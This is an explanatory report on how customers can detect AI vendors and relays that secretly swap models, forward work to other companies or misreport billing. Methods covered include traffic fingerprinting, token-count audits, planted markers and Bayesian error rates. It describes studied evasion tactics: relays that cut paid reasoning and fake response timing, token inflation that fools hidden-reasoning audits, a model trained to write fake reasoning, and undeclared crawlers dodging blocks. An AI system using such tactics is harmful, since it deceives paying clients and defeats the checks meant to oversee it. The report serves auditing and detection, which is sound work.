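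The researchers reached these ten models through the companies' own chat websites. The classifier may therefore have partly learned how each website packages its text, which would also explain why it rarely confused one company's models with another's. A vendor that forwards work to Claude and displays the answer on its own website would replace Anthropic's packaging with its own.

### What the later traffic study found

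Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) reported much higher accuracy in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to ten open models, 100 times each, and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the time with 20 candidates.

This accuracy depended more on bursts, meaning unbroken runs of packets in one direction, than on timing. Burst features alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for timing alone. Bursts reflect how the server splits and sends its text as well as how fast the model writes. The smallest burst in a reply was especially distinctive because its size hardly varied within a model but took eight different values across the ten models. This may be due to fixed records that the server software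 sends with the text.

Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier almost always recognised two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base. They conclude that the fingerprint belongs to the whole deployed system. An honest vendor running the claimed model on different server software could therefore appear dishonest to a client.

The conditions were also favourable. The researchers ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic at the earliest point on the network path, so the recordings had little of the noise that Alhazbi and colleagues found between Qatar and Sweden. The classifier always chose from a known list of models. When the researchers added instructions around the prompts without changing the task, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%.

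The prompt also affects the time gaps within a response. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) describe sending each of two prompts to a model about 100 times, recording the gaps, and using them to work out which of the two another user has sent. A client comparing a vendor with a reference should therefore send both the same prompts.

### Does the rhythm survive an agent?

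Alhazbi and colleagues considered a service that secretly passes prompts to another company's model and streams back the answers, but none of their trials included one. The closest was the VPN, which carries packets onward without reading or repackaging the text inside. They assumed that a service that hid its delegation wouldn't also disguise the timing, because delays would annoy users and arouse suspicion. This is plausible for a chat service that passes each token straight through.

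An agent can remove the other model's token timing from its output without trying to deceive anyone. If the contract-review agent waits for the other company's full findings and then rewrites them, the manufacturer receives text generated by the vendor's own model, at that model's pace. The other model's work appears only as a longer wait before the first token. If the vendor delivers the report as a finished file, the manufacturer has no gaps between tokens to measure.

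The traffic between the agent and its models would be more revealing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded this traffic for teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, and identified the kind of task about 86% of the time. But the manufacturer has no access to the link that carries this traffic.

A vendor can also fake its timing. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) built a test relay, a service that passes requests to a model and returns the answers. The relay cut the reasoning that the customer had paid for and adjusted its response times to match those of an honest service. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that operators could hide model fingerprints by sending text in batches, padding it or adding random delays, though they didn't test these defences.

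A vendor can fake a slow response by holding text back, but it can't send text before a model has written it. A long answer that arrives much faster than the claimed model would normally write it is therefore better evidence of substitution than a slow answer. Even then, the vendor may be using faster hardware or returning an answer stored from an earlier request.

### Why the speed of light doesn't help

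Cryptographers can detect relaying by timing alone, using a method Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). They wanted to stop an attacker from passing an identity check by relaying messages between the checker and a genuine key holder who is far away.

In their protocol, the key holder first commits to a secret string of bits. The checker then sends random bits one at a time, and the key holder answers each immediately with a bit that depends on both the challenge and the secret. The checker times every exchange. Afterwards, the key holder reveals the secret string and signs a record of the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the key holder can't be further away than:

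distance ≤ speed of light × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

A distant relay can't get the correct answer back in time, so it has to guess. Each guess succeeds half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

The protocol works because the processing takes almost no time. Every microsecond of uncertainty about the processing time adds 150 metres to the possible distance. An agent needs seconds to read a contract and write a report, and the client doesn't know exactly how many. If the uncertainty is two seconds, the bound is 300,000 kilometres. A signal in optical fibre can reach the far side of the Earth and return in about 0.2 seconds, so the vendor could forward the contract to any data centre in the world, and the added travel time would be well within the two-second uncertainty.

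Separating the timed exchange from the contract wouldn't solve the problem, because the vendor's server could prove it was nearby by answering the rapid questions, then send the contract elsewhere. Distance bounding locates the machine that holds a key, and the vendor doesn't need to hide where its own server is.

### What a low price can show

If a vendor charges less than the claimed model costs to run, a client may reasonably suspect that the vendor is running something cheaper. Suppose the claimed model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading a 40,000-token contract and writing a 2,000-token report would then cost the vendor $0.40 + $0.10 = $0.50. If the vendor charges $0.30 per contract, it seems to lose money on each one.

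This reasoning works only where the cost of the model makes up a large part of the price, as it does for companies that resell access to models. If the contract-review company charges $40 per contract, the model accounts for little more than 1% of that. Switching to a model at half the cost would save the company 25 cents per contract, and the client couldn't tell from the fee which model the company used.

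Caching can make the estimated cost badly wrong. Many services store the results of processing a piece of text and charge less when the same text appears again. The blogger who tried Kimi K3 sent 115 requests containing 13.64 million input tokens, and nearly 95% of those tokens came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, input cached at that rate costs about 15% of the full price. A client who ignored caching would overestimate the vendor's input costs almost sevenfold.

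The session cost $7.18 with K3. At Anthropic's list prices, the same traffic would have cost about $11.96 with Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Claude Fable 5, although those models might have used different numbers of tokens. A vendor that charged the Fable price and secretly used K3 would have kept the difference of almost $17. But a bill of $15 would not prove that the vendor had replaced Fable, because it might have negotiated a discount or be subsidising new customers.

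A suspiciously cheap service may also deliver the real model because someone else is paying for it. The proxy operators that Anthropic described used stolen cards and API keys. Their customers would have good reason to worry about their data, even though the service would pass a test of the model's identity.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well price predicts trouble at 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked each model 25 questions five times and compared its accuracy with that of the official service. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers enlarged it after a pilot study of cheap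 relays.

A flag here means that the answers differed in accuracy, which an added system prompt could also cause. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. Even a relay that charged the official price was inconsistent. It matched Astra's accuracy in the first round but fell about 25 percentage points short in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. Wu and colleagues think part of its traffic may have gone to a model with older knowledge.

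### What token counts can show

A client can learn more about the work from token counts than from a price, because it can check the counts against the official service. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and to the models' developers. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developers did.

On one question, the official Astra service counted 36 input tokens. Two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418, and all three listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached. We would expect a fixed, cached surplus if a relay added a long system prompt to every request. The three relays' counts are so close that they might share a supplier or use the same software, which would matter to a client looking for hidden delegation. But a relay can report any number, so false accounting could also produce these figures.

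All five relays with large surpluses were also flagged for accuracy in both rounds. If the extra tokens were real instructions, they might have caused the different answers even if the model was unchanged.

Six relays let customers check their balance automatically. All six charged the listed prices for the tokens they reported, to the cent. But one of them was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for thousands of tokens they hadn't sent. Correct arithmetic on a bill therefore doesn't show that the token counts are right.

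A client can learn more by varying the length of the text. Suppose the official service counts 1,000 tokens in a short contract and 10,000 in a long one. If the vendor reports 5,200 and 14,200, the surplus is the same 4,200 each time, which suggests added instructions. If it reports 1,300 and 13,000, the surplus grows with the text, which suggests a different tokenizer and so perhaps a different model. In general:

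reported count = a + b × official count

A large *a* points to added text, and a *b* that differs from 1 points to a different tokenizer or an inflated count. This works for a single model call, but an agent may read the same contract several times and add its own notes, so its total can differ from the official count for many ordinary reasons.

### Auditing the hidden reasoning

Output token counts are harder to check because many models reason at length before they answer, and their developers charge for this reasoning but hide it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a single request used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. Researchers have proposed several ways to audit such counts.

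*CoIn* (2025) requires the provider to commit to its hidden reasoning without revealing it. The provider turns the tokens into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and places them in a hash tree, which makes later changes detectable. The auditor checks a small sample, and a trained model judges whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the rest of the reasoning and to the answer, which should expose padding.

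PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing*, estimates how much reasoning a question and its answer probably required, and flags bills that are far from the estimate. It doesn't need a commitment for each answer.

Even visible text doesn't have a unique token count, because a tokenizer can split the same words in more than one way. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco et al., 2025), a provider could claim that "Tangier, Morocco" took seven tokens when the model had used four. The paper proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence over many answers until there is enough to conclude that a provider is misreporting.

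Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, attacked all three methods from the position of a dishonest provider. Against CoIn, they repeatedly copied the genuine reasoning, and the audit accepted counts inflated by 1,469% on average. That would turn a correct bill of $100 into about $1,569. Even when exact duplicates were rejected, small changes to each copy still allowed inflation of 687%.

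PALACE's estimate rose by 30% when the researchers rewrote the answers in a longer style. PALACE also relies on training data from the provider, and the researchers could inflate counts by 247% by tampering with that data. The statistical test of Velasco and colleagues did better, but a provider could still overstate its counts by about 51% without detection by mixing high and low reports.

In each case, the evidence comes from the company under audit. A vendor that forwards work to a model with hidden reasoning may never receive that reasoning, so it couldn't honestly make the commitment that CoIn requires. But it could invent some. Hoque and colleagues trained a small model to write fake reasoning that passed the audit. Even an accurate count of the text a model generated wouldn't show which company ran it.

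*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging for characters instead of tokens to remove the incentive to misreport. Anyone can count the characters in a visible answer. But that count doesn't depend on the model's tokenizer, so a client billed this way would lose one of its few clues to the model's identity.

### Checking whether extra payment buys extra work

Zhang, Zhang and Liu avoid token counts and response times because a relay controls both. Their test, SWAP, applies to models that let customers pay for more reasoning. It sends the same puzzle at the level the customer pays for and at a lower level, in random order, and compares the quality of the two answers. If the relay secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The probability that the more expensive request would get the better answer seven times in a row is then less than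 1%.

SWAP certified every honest service on the test relay and wrongly certified 3.7% of the dishonest ones, but none of those that faked their response times. In a test of seven commercial relays, six failed on at least one model. A failure isn't always proof of cheating, because only 20 of the 27 models in the main evaluation could be certified at all.

A client can learn little from a pass about where its contracts go, because the vendor could forward both requests to another company with the reasoning settings intact. That company's model would then do better work on the more expensive request.

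The study also shows that a relay's incentives depend on its pricing. A relay that charges per request or per month can increase its profit by buying less reasoning, since its revenue stays the same. One that adds a percentage to the price of each token earns more when it uses more reasoning, and some of the commercial relays in the study ran requests at a higher reasoning level than the customer had chosen.

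None of this helps the manufacturer much, because it pays the same flat fee whether the vendor reviews a contract itself or sends it to the second company. The second company bills the vendor, and the manufacturer has no right to see those invoices unless its contract with the vendor provides for an audit.

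## Can planted markers and outside logs reveal where the work went?

The manufacturer in the contract example can't see the second company's invoices, but it can plant something unique in one of its own contracts, such as an invented name or a link to its own web page, and watch for that item to turn up elsewhere. This can reveal a handoff that has no visible effect on the report, its price or its timing. Google, Reddit and Cloudflare have each planted markers to test another company's service. All three got striking results, but each time the other company disputed what the results meant.

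### What to plant

A unique string is text that exists nowhere else, such as the name of an invented supplier. The client later looks for it in search engines and asks other AI services about it. The string will surface only if a recipient stores and reuses the text, which may take months or never happen.

A unique web address leads to a page on the client's own server, which logs every visit. If the host name (the part of the address before the first single slash) is also unique, a lookup of that name reaches the client's own name server, so the client may learn of a recipient that never opened the page. But lookups usually come through a shared service, so they reveal less than page visits about who made them.

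A decoy credential is a password or API key that opens nothing of value and alerts its owner when someone tries it. Its use is hard to explain innocently, but an honest agent has no reason to log in with a password it finds in a contract, so most delegates would never set off the alert.

Every copy of the document needs its own marker. Suppose the manufacturer sends the vendor a test contract with a link ending in 7f3a and gives an agent on its own machines the same contract with a link ending in b91c. It also creates a third link, ending in c05e, that it never sends to anyone. If only the 7f3a link gets a visit, that visit almost certainly began with the vendor's copy. A real code should be much longer, since a program could quickly try all 65,536 codes of this length.

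### Controls

The vendor's own agent may have opened the 7f3a link, or the vendor's file store may check every link for malware, so a visit doesn't prove that the vendor delegated anything. The other two links are controls for these innocent causes.

- The link that the manufacturer never sent should get no visitors. If it does, someone is guessing addresses or the manufacturer's own systems are leaking them, and a visit to 7f3a could have the same cause.
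- The link given to the manufacturer's own agent shows what happens when an agent reads a contract without passing it on. This agent should resemble the vendor's, with similar browsing tools and malware checks, and the manufacturer should log its outgoing connections to confirm that it doesn't delegate.
- The manufacturer should also search for its strings and addresses before and during the test, because a marker that a search engine has indexed can reach anyone. Host names can leak in a less obvious way. The organisations that issue security certificates for websites publish the sites' names in public logs, and bots watch those logs for new sites. Putting the unique code after the slash avoids this leak.

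It also helps to send a marker to a system that the manufacturer knows delegates work, which it can build for this test. If that marker produces nothing, then getting nothing from the vendor's copy is only weak evidence that the vendor's system doesn't delegate.

The tester's own computers are another possible leak, and they turned out to be central to Google's test.

### Google's test of Bing

In 2010, Google began to suspect that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was copying its results. When users misspelled "tarsorrhaphy", an eye operation, Google corrected the spelling and returned results, while Bing found nothing. Later that summer, Bing began to show Google's first result for the misspelled word, without correcting the spelling.

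Google then invented about 100 queries, including nonsense such as "hiybbprqag", and set its search engine to return an unrelated page for each. There was no reason for any other search engine to connect the query with the page. Google's engineers typed the queries into Google's home page, using Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and clicked on the planted results. ITPro's *Microsoft and Google squabble over copy claims* quotes Amit Singhal, one of Google's search engineers, as saying that the planted results began to appear in Bing "within a couple weeks". Only seven to nine of the roughly 100 queries produced the planted page in Bing.

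Those few matches were still strong evidence, because Bing would hardly ever return the same unrelated page for a nonsense word by chance. But because the success rate was so low, a tester who had planted a single query would probably have found nothing and might have cleared Bing.

Microsoft denied cheating (Mintz, 2011, *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results*). Microsoft vice president Harry Shum explained the matches by saying that Bing used "clickstream" data from its browser toolbar, a record of what people do online, including their searches and clicks (Boulton, 2011, *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*). ITPro reported that, according to Shum, the data came from customers who had agreed to share it and was one of many inputs to Bing's rankings.

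If so, the planted results went from Google's page to an engineer's browser and then to Microsoft, without Bing having to contact Google. The test showed that Bing's results came from what Google had planted, but not whether Microsoft had singled out Google or learned from clicks on every website in the same way. A tester could check this by planting invented queries in other sites' search boxes and clicking on the results. The tester could also type some of Google's planted queries into a browser that sends Microsoft nothing, to see whether the browser was the only route.

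The manufacturer could be misled in the same way. If an employee opens the marked link in a browser that reports the pages it visits, a search company may receive the address without the vendor's involvement.

### Reddit's test post

Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and uses a language model to write answers with links to its sources. Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI but not to Perplexity. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies it accuses of scraping its posts from Google's search results: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

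Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity was answering queries with the post's contents. Reddit compared the post to a marked banknote and concluded that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" had scraped it from Google's result pages.

If Reddit had closed every other route, the post must have passed through Google. But the complaint describes the test in one short paragraph and mentions no date, query wording or control post. The wording matters because a model can repeat text that the user has just typed. A control post hidden from Google as well could have shown whether Reddit's own systems were leaking.

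Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show who collected the post from Google. In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) pointed to the words "and/or" and argued that Reddit was guessing who had done the scraping. It also said that, by Reddit's own account, Perplexity might have got Google's results from someone other than SerpApi. MLex's *Perplexity AI says it should not face Reddit's US DMCA claims* (2026) quotes an earlier motion, in which Perplexity said it "sits downstream of any alleged circumvention".

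This defence helps Perplexity only if another company did the fetching, which is close to what a client testing for hidden delegation wants to know. Perplexity did not confirm such an arrangement. Reddit's evidence was that SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer.

In its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), Reddit replied that the court had to draw reasonable inferences in Reddit's favour at this stage, including that Perplexity itself had got past Google's defences to obtain the post. That rule governs which claims may proceed and doesn't make Reddit's inference more likely to be true. Reddit also argued that a company that uses a scraping service is responsible for the scraping, whoever built the tool.

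According to figures from Google's records that Reddit obtained by subpoena, the three scraping companies opened about 3.1 billion search result pages containing Reddit data between 1 and 13 July 2025. SerpApi accounted for about 1.84 billion, Oxylabs for 0.78 billion and AWMProxy for 0.48 billion. These totals don't show which customers the companies were working for or which company, if any, fetched the test post. Google's records for the few hours between the post's publication and Perplexity's answer would be much more useful, since hardly anyone else would have had a reason to open a results page containing the post.

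MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Paul Engelmayer had let Reddit's main claims go ahead. The claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that bans bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. The control in this case was SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors off its result pages.

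According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge found it plausible that Perplexity was directly responsible, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the scraping and ran the queries itself. The judge dismissed one claim against SerpApi, along with the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but kept the conspiracy claim. The ruling assumes that Reddit's allegations are true, so it doesn't establish who fetched the post.

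The case was still ongoing in early December 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that the judge has also allowed part of the case against Oxylabs to continue. Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence, and SerpApi has filed an antitrust counterclaim. SerpApi says in a public reply that it accesses and organises search results, and accuses Reddit of hampering competition in search.

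Google's records linked almost half a billion page views to AWMProxy, but Reddit still hasn't been able to find the company and serve it with the lawsuit, so AWMProxy isn't taking part.

### What a server log holds

When someone opens a planted link, the client's server normally records the following details.

| Detail | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Page requested | Which marked copy the link came from | Anyone who receives the link later will request the same page |
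| Time | How soon after the contract went out the visit came | A recipient may save documents and open their links days later |
| IP address | The machine that connected to the server | That machine may be relaying a request for someone else |
| Network owner, which the client looks up from the address | The company responsible for that block of addresses | It is often a cloud company or an internet provider that knows nothing about the contract |
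| User agent, a line of text that names the visiting software | What the software calls itself | Anyone can copy another program's line |

Suppose that nine seconds after the manufacturer sends the marked contract, someone opens the link from a large cloud company's address, with the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser. The code and the timing make it very likely that the contract led to the visit. But the visitor could be the vendor's agent on rented servers, the second company's agent on the same cloud, or a browsing service that either of them hired.

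The cloud company probably knows which customer was using the address at that moment, but it is unlikely to tell a stranger without a court order. It may give the address to another customer within an hour, so the manufacturer needs to record the exact time and ask who was using the address then.

Proxy servers make the visitor even harder to identify. As Reddit explains, a visit through a proxy appears to come from the proxy's IP address and location. Oxylabs advertises more than 62,000 addresses in New York, so a visit from a home connection there may not come from anyone who lives in that home. In January 2026, Reddit noticed requests from home IP addresses for far more data than a person could read, and it suspected one of the defendants but did not say which. Perplexity answered that only Reddit's suspicion connected the traffic to any of them.

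Operators that want websites to recognise them can publish a list of their IP addresses or sign their requests cryptographically, and both work better than a user agent. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. A valid signature identifies whoever holds the key, even if the request comes from a rented machine. Many honest programs don't sign their requests, so a missing signature reveals very little.

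### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites and sells protection against unwanted bots. Some of its customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked its crawlers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company tested this. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file to each requesting that bots stay away, and blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly identifies as its own. It then asked Perplexity about the domains, and Perplexity described their contents in detail.

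The questions specified which sites Perplexity should look at, so visits to them were expected. The important finding was that when Cloudflare blocked the declared crawler, it saw requests from software identified as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from several networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

Two further results strengthen the link to Perplexity. When Cloudflare also blocked the undeclared visitor, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lost details from the original pages, which suggests that those visits had supplied the details. Cloudflare also ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read the robots.txt file and stopped, and no other visitor followed. ChatGPT stopped again when Cloudflare removed the robots.txt restriction but showed it a block page. If stray bots had been visiting every new domain, Cloudflare should have seen them in the ChatGPT test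 too.

Cloudflare also used machine learning and network signals to identify what it believed was the same undeclared crawler on tens of thousands of domains. It estimated that this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler.

In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for other people's traffic. Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests came from Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for its customers. It said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also accused Cloudflare of either seeking publicity or failing at basic traffic analysis.

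If Perplexity's numbers are right, its own requests made up at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to it. That is quite possible, because many customers of one browsing service may use the same software and networks, and a method that identifies the service could easily attribute all their traffic to one customer.

The reply is a much weaker explanation for the test domains, because Perplexity's answers contained details from those pages. If Browserbase fetched them, Perplexity was using an outside company that the website owner couldn't recognise from the site's logs. The marker tied the content to Perplexity's answers, but the logs did not show who ran the machines that collected it. Cloudflare's only evidence about the millions of other requests was that the visits looked alike. Browserbase's account records for the hours of the test could show whether Perplexity had ordered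 the visits.

A service that only opens pages is a tool rather than a delegate, and it needs only the address to do so. If a manufacturer traced a visit to its planted page back to Browserbase, it would know that Browserbase had received the page's address, but the contract might never have left the vendor.

### Delegates that only read

Planted web pages worked on Perplexity because its task involves opening pages, but an agent can review a contract without opening any. If the vendor's agent sends the full text to another company's model, that model can treat the link as plain text and return a list of risky clauses without visiting the page. The manufacturer's log then stays empty even though the second company has received the contract.

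Even when the other company's model requests the linked page, the manufacturer will see the vendor's address if the vendor's software fetches the page. It would see the same address if the vendor's own model had made the request. Some model providers run browsing tools on their own servers, and in that case the visit could come from the provider's network.

An empty log is therefore weak evidence that the vendor did the work itself. Suppose one delegate in ten opens the link, and agents that don't delegate never open it. The log would then be empty 90% of the time with delegation and 100% of the time without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The real share of delegates that open links could be lower, because careful developers may stop their agents from following links in documents in case a page contains malicious instructions.

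A unique string can mark a request without anyone having to open a page, but the client needs some way to find it again. If a Kimi user had planted one in a request that Moonshot relayed to Claude, the string would have ended up in Anthropic's records, where the user couldn't search for it. A model trained on the text might repeat the string months later, but it may not if the string appeared only once in a huge training set.

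Planting more markers would help against a delegate that opens links occasionally, but not against one that never does.

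## How often would a finding of hidden delegation be wrong?

If one of these tests flags the contract-review agent, the chance that the vendor really passed work on depends on both the test's error rates and how common hidden delegation is among vendor agents. Nobody has measured the latter. If hidden delegation is uncommon, even a good test can be wrong about half of the agents it flags.

### From a flag to a probability

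Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change a probability. It is simplest in odds form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If a test flags 90% of the agents that pass work on and 5% of those that don't, the ratio is 18. The odds after a flag are then 18 to 19, so the probability that a flagged agent passes work on is about 49%.

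Counting agents gives the same answer. Of 1,000 agents, 50 pass work on and 950 don't. The test flags 45 of the 50 and about 48 of the 950, so slightly more than half of the flagged agents are honest. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would flag only about 10 honest agents, and the probability that a flagged agent passed work on would rise from 49% to about 83%. If the test instead caught all 50 but its false-positive rate stayed the same, that probability would rise only to 51%.

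| Base rate | Probability after a flag, 5% false-positive rate | Probability after a flag, 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

This calculation must use the false-positive rate for hidden delegation, but most published rates are for model substitution or for any difference between two sets of answers. A test for any difference correctly flags a new system prompt, but that flag is a false positive when a client is checking for hidden delegation.

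### What a small validation study can show

Researchers usually estimate a test's error rates from a small number of cases. For example, Fang and colleagues' test of obscure facts raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. If the true false-positive rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 16 is (1 − p)¹⁶. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 17%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit. By the same reasoning, detecting 155 substitutions out of 155 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 98%.

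With a 98% detection rate, a 17% false-positive rate and a 5% base rate, a flagged agent would have only a 23% chance of having passed work on. If the true false-positive rate is close to zero, that chance is close to 100%. A client can't tell from a perfect record in 16 controls which false-positive rate is closer to the truth. To show that the rate is below 1%, a test would need 299 independent honest controls without a false alarm.

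The 155 substitutions were not fully independent, because they were pairings of the same 16 models. A set of questions that distinguishes Claude from one substitute will probably distinguish it from others. If the 155 results contained only as much information as 16 independent ones, the lower limit on the detection rate would be 83% instead of 98%.

The honest controls also reuse models. Fang and colleagues later tested 28 models without a false alarm, but 15 of them were among the original 16. Counting each model once gives 29 controls and an upper limit of about 10% on the false-alarm rate. Their 30 honest trials with altered prompts and settings used only five models. With no false alarms, the upper limit would be about 10% for 30 independent trials but 45% for five.

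Answers within a single audit can also depend on each other. The test sends questions in batches of ten, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared request or a temporary condition on the server could affect several answers at once. They calculate their p-values assuming that this doesn't happen. When they test for partial forwarding, they avoid this assumption by treating each batch as one observation.

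### When the vendor passes on only some of the work

Suppose the vendor passes on a share f of requests, and a planted marker in a forwarded request has a probability v of producing a visible hit. Each marker then produces a hit with probability fv, and the chance that n markers all miss is:

(1 − fv)ⁿ

In Google's test of Bing, seven to nine of about 100 planted queries worked, so 8% is a reasonable illustration for v.

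| Share of requests passed on | Markers needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36 |
| 20% | 186 |
| 5% | About 750 |
| 1% | About 3,700 |

At 50 contracts a day, the manufacturer would need three weeks to send 750 marked contracts, and it would have to mark every contract it sent, including the real ones.

The formula assumes that the vendor chooses which requests to forward at random and that each marker has an independent 8% chance. Either assumption may be false. If 8% of downstream providers open every link and the rest open none, adding markers can't raise the detection rate above 8%. And f has to be the share of requests like the test requests that the vendor forwards, which could be zero if the vendor forwards selectively, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

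More markers also mean more chances of a false alarm. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, analyze this trade-off for a test called IRIS. The tester asks a model for random digits or coin flips, because models have characteristic biases when generating them. An answer that would be unusual for the claimed model counts as a "tell". If an honest service produces a tell with probability a on each request, the chance of at least one false tell in m requests is 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

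False positives are a serious problem for planted links. If one link in 1,000 is visited for innocent reasons, a client who plants 750 has a 53% chance of at least one false positive. To keep that chance to 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 15,000. The client could instead wait for several visits before concluding that the agent delegated, but would then need to plant even more links.

IRIS can work with far fewer requests because a substitute's tells are often much more common than 8%. For a typical pair of clearly different models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin needed about 64 requests when the service forwarded 5% of its traffic, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Halving the forwarded share doubles the number of requests needed, or quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap so much that no single answer is a good tell.

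These figures come from a diagnostic comparison. The version of IRIS meant for real audits used 80 requests and detected forwarding 85% of the time when 30% of requests were forwarded, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The researchers simulated the forwarding by mixing real answers from commercial models. The detection rate covers 218 of 272 model pairs, excluding the 54 that were hardest to tell apart.

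Fang and colleagues got a much worse result when they ran IRIS on 16 honest services and it raised four false alarms. At a 5% base rate and 85% detection, a flag from IRIS would mean a 72% chance of forwarding if the false-positive rate is 1.7%, but only a 15% chance if it is 25%. The gap is unlikely to be random, since four out of 16 implies a true rate of at least about 7%. The two teams used different set-ups, and Fang and colleagues were comparing IRIS with their own method. A client should measure the false-positive rate in conditions like its own before relying on either figure.

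### Testing many vendors

If a company tests 20 honest vendors at a 5% false-positive rate, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. If it tests the same honest vendor every month for a year, it has a 46% chance of flagging that vendor at least once.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. With the Šidák correction, 20 independent tests each get a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, applied this correction to all its comparisons. But a stricter threshold misses more of the vendors that do pass work on.

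A large number of flags can still show that something is wrong in a market. In one part of their audit of resellers, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. If all 28 had served the official models, a 5% false-positive rate would have produced one or two flags on average, and seven or more would have occurred in fewer than one in 2,000 audits. Some of the endpoints therefore almost certainly differed from the official models. One or two of the seven flags could still be false alarms, and the count doesn't show which.

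### Signals with a common cause

If a client runs two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, and both flag the agent, the combined ratio is 18 × 18 = 324. At a 5% base rate, that raises the probability of hidden delegation to 94%.

But the tests may not be independent. Suppose the first test compares wording and the second compares token counts, and an honest vendor adds a long system prompt. The prompt changes the wording and increases the token count, so both tests flag the vendor. The correct calculation uses the second signal's probability given the first:

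ratio for both = ratio for the first × P(second | first, work passed on) ÷ P(second | first, work not passed on)

In the extreme case, added system prompts cause all the false alarms, and any honest vendor that fails one test fails both, so both tests flag 5% of honest vendors. If the tests miss independently, both flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of vendors that pass work on. The combined ratio is then 0.81 ÷ 0.05, or about 16, and the probability of hidden delegation is 46%, so the second flag adds no support for the finding.

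Something like this may explain why the relays with large token surpluses in the study by Wu and colleagues also failed the accuracy test. Repeating the same test would catch a false alarm caused by an unlucky sample of answers, but not one caused by a permanent feature of the vendor's system.

A second signal is most useful if it has different innocent explanations from the first. For example, a system prompt can make a report's wording unusual, and a malware scanner can open a planted link from another company's server, but neither would cause both signals.

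### How often crowd workers passed tasks to a chatbot

Researchers have studied a similar problem with crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks and can secretly give the work to a chatbot. The researcher who hired them sees only the finished answer, much as the manufacturer sees only the report.

In about June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They analysed 46 summaries by 44 workers. The task came from an earlier experiment, so they already had summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They trained their own classifier on those and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

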